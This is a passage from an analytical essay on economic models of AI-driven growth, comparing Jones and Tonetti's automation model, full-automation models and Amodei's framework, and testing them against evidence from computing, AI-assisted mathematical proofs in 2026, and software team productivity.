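| Growth per year | 2.5% by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 |
| Income in 2060 | 13% above the old trend | infinite |

A real economy would run short of energy or land before income became infinite, so the equations have stopped describing one by that point. The dates in the fast case also depend on growth having already jumped to 4.2% when the simulation starts. Charles Jones's slides from May show slightly faster growth in both cases, including 13% a year by 2040 in the fast one.

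The forecasts also depend on whether people will always have to do some of the essential tasks. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that seems likely to need people for decades include calming a patient with dementia during the night and rewiring a renovated building. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people improve at their tasks. If machines eventually do every task, growth explodes. But in the slower forecast, growth is almost the same in both cases for 75 years, so we couldn't tell from growth figures over the next few decades which one to expect.

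Even the slower forecast becomes dramatic eventually. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback with a number, Φ, which is above 1 if growth explodes. If Φ is below 1 and the share of income going to machines stays stable, growth settles at

population growth × Φ ÷ (1 − Φ).

The slower forecast has a Φ of 0.95, so with population growth of 1% a year, income per person would eventually grow by 19% a year. With a Φ of 0.90, it would grow by only 9%. The model is therefore much more informative about the next few decades than about the distant future.

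### Asking ChatGPT

No statistical agency records what share of tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it. For each industry, the tool listed 100 to 150 essential tasks that people could do in principle and that had existed throughout the period. It then estimated how fully machines did each task in different years. The automation share is the simple average of these estimates.

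A historian might judge the same tasks quite differently, and the list leaves out work that didn't exist in 1950, such as repairing computers. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti called this measurement the key "weak link" in their results and planned to improve it.

One of the main findings of *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) is that machines have improved faster than people, but halving the estimated rate of automation reduces the lower bound on the difference from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. In their January slides, Jones and Tonetti used σ = 1/2 and estimated that stopping automation in 1950 would have eliminated at least 134% of productivity growth, so productivity would have fallen. With the rate of automation halved, the estimated loss was at least 45% of productivity growth.

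The March draft doesn't repeat the forecasts with a halved rate, but it gives an approximate formula for Φ:

Φ ≈ [people's own improvement + x ÷ (1 − σ)] ÷ growth of the economy.

With improvement of 0.5%, x = 1.7% and growth of 3%, Φ is about 1. Halving x reduces Φ to about 0.57, and growth would eventually settle at 1.3% a year. In the fast case, Φ falls from about 2 to 1.1, so growth would still explode, but much later. This is only a rough check, because a lower rate of automation would change other parts of the model, but it suggests that the slower forecast depends heavily on ChatGPT's answers.

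### A much lower estimate

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated AI's effect on productivity by multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI would change by the average cost saving. He expected firms to find it profitable to use AI for about 4.6% of tasks within ten years, saving roughly 15% of the cost of each. That gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. According to Jones and Tonetti, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of his figures and calculated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year.

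Acemoglu's method, like the earlier rule for small improvements in research machines, is reliable for small cost savings and needs no value for σ. But he based his figures on the AI of the early 2020s and left out AI's effect on research, so they aren't a forecast of powerful AI's effects, since powerful AI would do far more than 4.6% of tasks.

### When machines can do nearly all the work

In a 2023 review, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued that AI could cause explosive growth because it can be manufactured, unlike human workers. A firm that doubles its machines but not its staff usually gets less than twice the output. If AI can do the work of people, the economy can double both its machines and its workforce and get twice the output. Better ideas then raise output further. Erdil and Besiroglu added that AI workers could multiply much faster than people, and that automating many tasks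 within a few years would bring a large jump in output.

If machines did all the work, including building more machines, growth would still depend on how productive they were and how much of their output was reinvested. Suppose machines worth $100 produce $40 of output a year. If their owners reinvest 20% of the output and 5% of the machines wear out each year, the stock grows by $8 − $5, or 3% a year. Growth would rise to 19% if the owners reinvested 60% of the output, or if they still reinvested 20% but the machines were three times as productive.

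Full automation therefore doesn't guarantee immediate explosive growth. But it allows the economy to grow without more people, and growth keeps rising if research keeps improving the machines.

Epoch AI's 2025 GATE model links the timing of automation to investment. Investors pay for chips and AI research, which allow AI to do more tasks. The extra output then pays for more chips. Investors who expect large profits from automation have reason to spend heavily before most of it happens.

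Erdil and Besiroglu considered several objections, including regulation, physical bottlenecks and slow automation. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could replace human labor broadly, but that high confidence wasn't justified. This is sensible because their argument explains what would follow from near-complete automation but can't establish when it will happen.

The economist Pascual Restrepo divides work into *bottleneck work*, which is essential for continued growth, and *supplementary work*, which isn't. Producing energy is probably bottleneck work, while live theater is probably supplementary. In his 2025 model, computers can do all economically valuable work given enough computing power. As computing power grows, the economy automates all the bottleneck work, but people may keep doing some of the supplementary work.

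Restrepo's model reverses what Baumol's cost disease does to wages. In Baumol's account, barbers' pay rises as shirt-making becomes more productive because only people can cut hair. In Restrepo's, a worker can't earn more for long than it would cost to do the same job with computing power. If that computing power cost $5 an hour, wages for the job would approach $5, and labor's share of total income would shrink toward zero. In Jones and Tonetti's case where some essential tasks always need people, labor's share rises toward 100% instead.

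### Two replies to the slow forecast

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, responded to the January version of Jones and Tonetti's model. He considers it a reasonable way to measure past automation, but sees nothing in it that is specific to AI. He suggests five changes:

- **Directed research.** New ideas improve machines by the same percentage at every task, but companies have strong reasons to work on the bottlenecks.
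- **Self-improvement.** The model has a single stock of ideas, so it can't show AI research speeding itself up.
- **Different rules for research.** AI may make it easier to combine past ideas and choose promising experiments, so estimates from earlier decades may no longer apply.
- **Digital workers.** Companies could invest directly in AI labor, which would grow much faster than the human workforce.
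- **Joint work.** AI may help people do bottleneck tasks better without taking them over.

Companies already had reasons to direct research at bottlenecks between 1950 and 2023, so the historical data include some of its effect. This weakens the objection about directed research, which would be stronger if AI made research on the hardest tasks much more effective than before. Adding digital workers also makes little difference if they do only tasks that machines in the model could already do.

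Joint work could matter more. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve at their tasks by only 0.5% a year, a figure they chose by judgment. If AI raised it to 5%, growth would eventually fall to 5% a year, not 0.5%, even if 3% of tasks always needed people. Coey acknowledges that such changes are much easier to suggest than to model.

Bayesian Investor accepts more of the model but predicts that general-purpose robots will be about as capable as a typical human worker by around the end of the decade. He argues that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, which is too early to show the effect of AI that can learn many different tasks. He also argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links no longer involve human labor.

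That is correct for σ between human and automated tasks. But the post also predicts that energy will limit growth after 2030, and then it would matter how easily other inputs can replace energy. The prediction about robots is also less certain than the one about software, because it relies partly on METR's finding that AI can complete increasingly long tasks, which is based mostly on computer work.

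### Amodei and the growth models

Amodei's framework overlaps with these models, but it asks a somewhat different question.

| | Amodei | Jones and Tonetti's model | Full-automation models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What limits growth | Slow experiments, data, complexity, human rules and physical laws | Tasks that people still do | Investment in machines and computing power |
| Whether the limits weaken | Mostly, as AI finds ways around them | Yes, as machines take over more tasks | Mostly, though energy, land or law may remain |
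| Time horizon | Five to ten years after powerful AI | Several decades | Depends on when AI can do nearly all work |
| What grows | Mainly science and health | Income per person | Total output |

The factors that limit scientific progress can differ from those that limit economic growth. A machine couldn't take over the year spent observing patients in a drug trial, so that year doesn't fit naturally into an economic model that divides work into tasks. Caring for a patient with dementia does fit such a model, but it hardly limits the discovery of new drugs. An economy could therefore have fast science and slow growth, or the reverse.

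Amodei agrees with Jones and Tonetti more than their forecasts suggest. Working around a limit is similar to automating a weak link, and both happen faster as technology improves. Amodei expects AI to speed up this process greatly, while Jones and Tonetti assume in their slower forecast that past patterns of automation will continue.

Amodei counts from the arrival of powerful AI, while Jones and Tonetti count calendar years and don't assume that powerful AI arrives at all. Amodei would reject the assumption that automation continues at its old pace, so growth of 2.5% by 2075 is not a direct answer to him, and the fast case is a better comparison.

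**Progress and income.** A cure that gives people ten more healthy years may add little to measured output, and could even reduce it if hospitals have fewer patients to treat. A century of medical progress in a decade could therefore occur alongside modest growth in income. Conversable Economist suggests that better health and other gains from AI research may matter more to people than economic growth.

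### Turning one forecast into another

At σ = 0.3, the growth of 10–20% a year that Amodei mentioned in 2026 requires machines to take over 6% to 12% of the remaining human work each year, about four to seven times the historical rate. Over ten years, machines would take over between half and nearly three-quarters of the work people do now.

If cognitive work earns half of all wages, as Jones and Tonetti assume in their example, AI could reach the lower figure by automating all cognitive work. The higher figure would also require robots to do a large share of physical work.

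This calculation assumes that the machines already in use improve or multiply fast enough to keep up. If AI automated all cognitive work in ten years but trucks, factories and power stations stayed as they are, output would rise by only the 48% calculated above, or 4% a year. The 10% forecast also depends on a large increase in physical equipment.

Smaller disagreements about σ matter less here than they did for the caps. Growth of 10% a year would require automating a little under 5% of the remaining human work each year if σ is 0.5, and just over 6% if σ is 0.3.

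Suppose instead that AI automates 95% of the economy in ten years but can never do the rest. At σ = 0.3, output rises by about 14% a year if nobody changes jobs and by about 47% a year if all the displaced workers move into the remaining tasks. People living through that decade would probably call that a growth explosion. Afterward, growth would slow to the rate at which people improved at the last 5% of the work.

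## Checking the estimates against past and present evidence

Nobody can check a ten-year forecast yet, but the formulas behind it can be checked against cases that have already happened. A surge in one input should speed up progress greatly where that input has a large cost share, and very little where its share is small. If σ is 1/2 and the other inputs stay fixed, a hundredfold improvement in an input with a 95% cost share raises output about 17-fold, while the same improvement in an input with a 3% share raises it by 3%. Computing since the 1970s is an example of a small share, mathematics in 2026 is close to the opposite extreme, and software lies between them.

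### A hundred million times more computing

Charles Jones points out that a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive. American income per person kept growing at about 2% a year, which multiplies it by 2.7 over 50 years. Jones's explanation is that people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

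The CES function shows how much we can infer from this. The table assumes computing starts at 3% of national income, close to its share today, and becomes 100 million times as abundant while doing the same tasks.

| σ | Factor by which output rises | Computing's share of income afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.03 | almost zero |
| 0.9 | 1.27 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 1.74 | 3% |
| 1.1 | 3.8 | 14% |
| 2 | about 90,000 | 99.7% |

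Growth alone rules out a σ of 1.1 or more, because computing would then have added more growth than took place. It doesn't rule out a σ of 1, since computing would then account for a little over half of the growth.

At σ = 1/2, computing's share of income should have fallen almost to zero, but it is still about 3%. The table holds the set of tasks fixed, while in reality computers took over many new ones, from typesetting to navigation, which kept the share up. The fall in the share since the late 1990s is still the better evidence that σ is below 1.

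One objection is that computers did only narrow tasks, while AI may do most tasks. The share of tasks does matter a great deal. In Jones's illustration, a business depends on 20 links, and making 17 of them infinitely strong may have only modest effects. If the links have equal weights, the formula gives a factor of 2.3 at σ = 0.3 and 6.7 at σ = 1/2, whereas making one link infinitely strong adds 5% or less. The history of computing is evidence about σ, but very weak evidence about how many tasks AI will take over.

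Jones and Tonetti also give the objection some support, since they attribute most past productivity growth to machines taking on more tasks. Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. But he expects the change to take time, and cites self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a famous robot-car race in 2005.

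Computing is also a weak test because economists explained the slow growth after it happened. Conversable Economist (2026) points out that someone in 1970 who knew how cheap computing would become might well have predicted that most workers would be obsolete.

### Mathematics in six months

Mathematicians need little besides thought, so abundant intelligence should affect mathematics first and most. Three results from 2026 fit that prediction.

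In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős proposed in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the mathematician Tim Gowers noted that the model used some difficult mathematics that people had developed, but he thought no human should get credit for the solution.

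By July, a mathematician working with the AI model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture says that a polynomial map that passes a simple test at every point can be undone by another polynomial map. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Terence Tao noted that people can verify the example extremely quickly, but that a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find it.

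The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, describes where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove it but found a related result in the attempt. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had produced with Claude. Alpöge proposed combining two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and Claude did much of the rest.

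Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that within a day, dozens of people had compiled the proof and several independent programs had accepted it. This quick checking is one reason mathematics could move so fast, whereas a drug developer would need years of trials to reach comparable certainty.

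The speed surprised people who knew the field. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). A group of forecasters with strong records had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the seven Millennium problems by the end of the year.

These results are strong evidence that progress can speed up sharply in fields where the work is almost entirely thinking. We can't calculate a speedup multiple from them, because nobody has a good unit for mathematical progress, and AI companies choose which problems to attempt and which successes to announce. The results also don't show that the same models can do everything else. Williams raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

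### Proofs that nobody has read

In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that the race to solve famous problems was harming their subject. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but regarded solutions as a proxy for the real goal of understanding. By that measure, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis has so far achieved much less, because no human could reasonably claim to understand it, according to the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

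Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof would take about 60,000 pages if written out in ordinary mathematics. A mathematician reading 20 pages every working day would need about 12 years to finish it. Alpöge suspects that most of it is unnecessary, so a shorter version may appear much sooner.

Whether human understanding is the new scarce factor depends on what we count as output. Suppose mathematicians prove 1,000 theorems a year and have time to absorb 1,000. If AI raises the number of proofs to 10,000, output grows tenfold when we count theorems proved but stays the same when we count theorems absorbed, because readers' time is the limit.

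The medalists' measure makes most sense for problems whose answer has little direct use. One example is the Navier-Stokes problem, which is about whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Five days before OpenAI announced a solution, Tao (2026) wrote that an answer wouldn't radically change how people model the weather or the climate. He feared that an AI solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. Understanding is less essential for a theorem that other proofs rely on. A later proof in Lean can use the Riemann result even if nobody has understood it, so AI systems could keep building on such theorems.

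AI may also make reading faster. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. An expert had been reading the draft for months. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within about eight hours. Finding an error is easier than absorbing a new idea, but it takes a lot of a referee's time.

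AI-assisted proofs can also be readable. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three results announced on November 20 by how well people had digested them. A proof about the Euler equations, which also describe fluid flow, ranked first. It was written for human readers with heavy AI assistance. The Riemann proof ranked last.

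A readable explanation is only useful if it matches the proof. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result didn't match the written one. So even if the code passes Lean's check, the written argument that people study may be wrong.

For now, understanding looks scarcer than proof. On December 1, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theater to hear about the Riemann result, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Better data may come from Hexagon, a new site for mathematics papers. Quanta Magazine reports that the site requires contributors to disclose how much of an AI-written text they understand.

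The natural sciences show signs of a similar gap. Oettl cites a 2026 analysis by Hao and colleagues of 41 million papers, in which scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as others and received 4.8 times as many citations. But the range of topics studied shrank by 4.6%, and researchers engaged with one another's follow-up work 22% less. More productive scientists may have adopted AI sooner, so the threefold difference probably overstates AI's effect.

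### Code written and products delivered

Software should be nearly as favorable to AI as mathematics, since programs can be tested without experiments on cells or patients. In one 2023 experiment that Oettl cites, programmers with an AI assistant finished a task 55.8% faster. But when whole teams are measured, the gains in what they deliver are smaller. Similarly, Anthropic's code grew faster than its models improved.

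In 2025 Faros AI, a company that sells tools for measuring software teams, published data on more than 10,000 developers. Those on teams that used AI heavily completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more code changes, but review time rose 91%. Faros found no measurable improvement for companies as a whole.

The average number of items in a queue equals their arrival rate multiplied by their average wait. If the review figure measures waiting time, about 3.8 times as many changes (1.98 × 1.91) were in review on average. Faster coding had moved much of the delay to review.

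Google's DORA program, which surveys software teams, found a similar problem with testing. In 2024, teams that used more AI delivered slightly less and had noticeably less stable releases. In 2025, teams that used more AI delivered more, but their releases were still less stable. This suggests that teams were learning to work around whatever had slowed delivery, but not whatever made releases unstable.

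Both sets of figures predate the coding agents of 2026, which can also test and review code, so the queues may be shorter now. Teams that use AI heavily may also differ from other teams in ways unrelated to AI. The figures are better evidence of where work piles up than of how much AI speeds up software development today.

Oettl helps explain the pattern by contrasting drugs, which are delayed by clinical trials, with software, which AI can test digitally. In his third case, chip design, AI lays out circuits in hours instead of months, but engineers still have to choose the chip's purpose and architecture, and a factory has to make it reliably.

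The team data suggest that Oettl's account of software is a little too optimistic. An automated test can show that a program does what the test specifies, but someone still has to judge whether the specification was right and whether customers want the product. If a company tries out a feature on its users for two weeks, writing the code faster with AI doesn't shorten the trial.

Oettl expects the value of judgment to rise as AI takes over routine coding, and early employment data are consistent with this. He cites a Federal Reserve study by Crane and Soto that found about 500,000 fewer coders in the United States than there would have been if earlier trends had continued. The number of coders still grew, but more slowly, and a general slump in technology hiring may explain part of the gap.

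### Results that would count against the framework

All three cases fit the framework, but we already knew how they had turned out. To answer the objection that the framework can fit any outcome, a forecaster needs to say in advance which results would not fit it.

Suppose a laboratory science starts producing ten times as many useful findings with no change in the number of experiments, how long each takes, or how many rounds they need. If analysis had a third of the budget, even infinitely good analysis could produce this gain only if σ were at least 0.85, well above the 0.3 to 0.6 that present evidence supports. Slow experiments would then limit progress less than Amodei thinks. The result would also favor the model of Agrawal and colleagues, in which better choices multiply the yield of each test, over Benjamin Jones's model.

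The test has to count findings across the field. A single project with six years of unavoidable waiting can't finish in one year, so if one appeared to, it would show only that someone had overestimated the wait.

If AI took over nearly all the work in a field that needs no experiments, and progress stayed at its old pace for years, the framework would have left out whatever was holding the field back. Forecasters would have to choose a measure of progress beforehand, because in mathematics the number of theorems proved and the number people understand could support opposite conclusions.

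If review limits how much software a company delivers, adding review capacity should increase deliveries. The company could test this by doubling the number of reviewers on a randomly chosen half of its teams. If those teams delivered no more than the others, review would not be the bottleneck.

**A rising share of spending on the same tasks.** Suppose AI does a fixed set of tasks that take up a third of a laboratory's budget, and the price of AI falls tenfold. If σ is 1/2, the laboratory should end up spending about 14% of its budget on those tasks. If it spent 83% instead, σ would be 2, and the gains from cheaper intelligence would have no cap.
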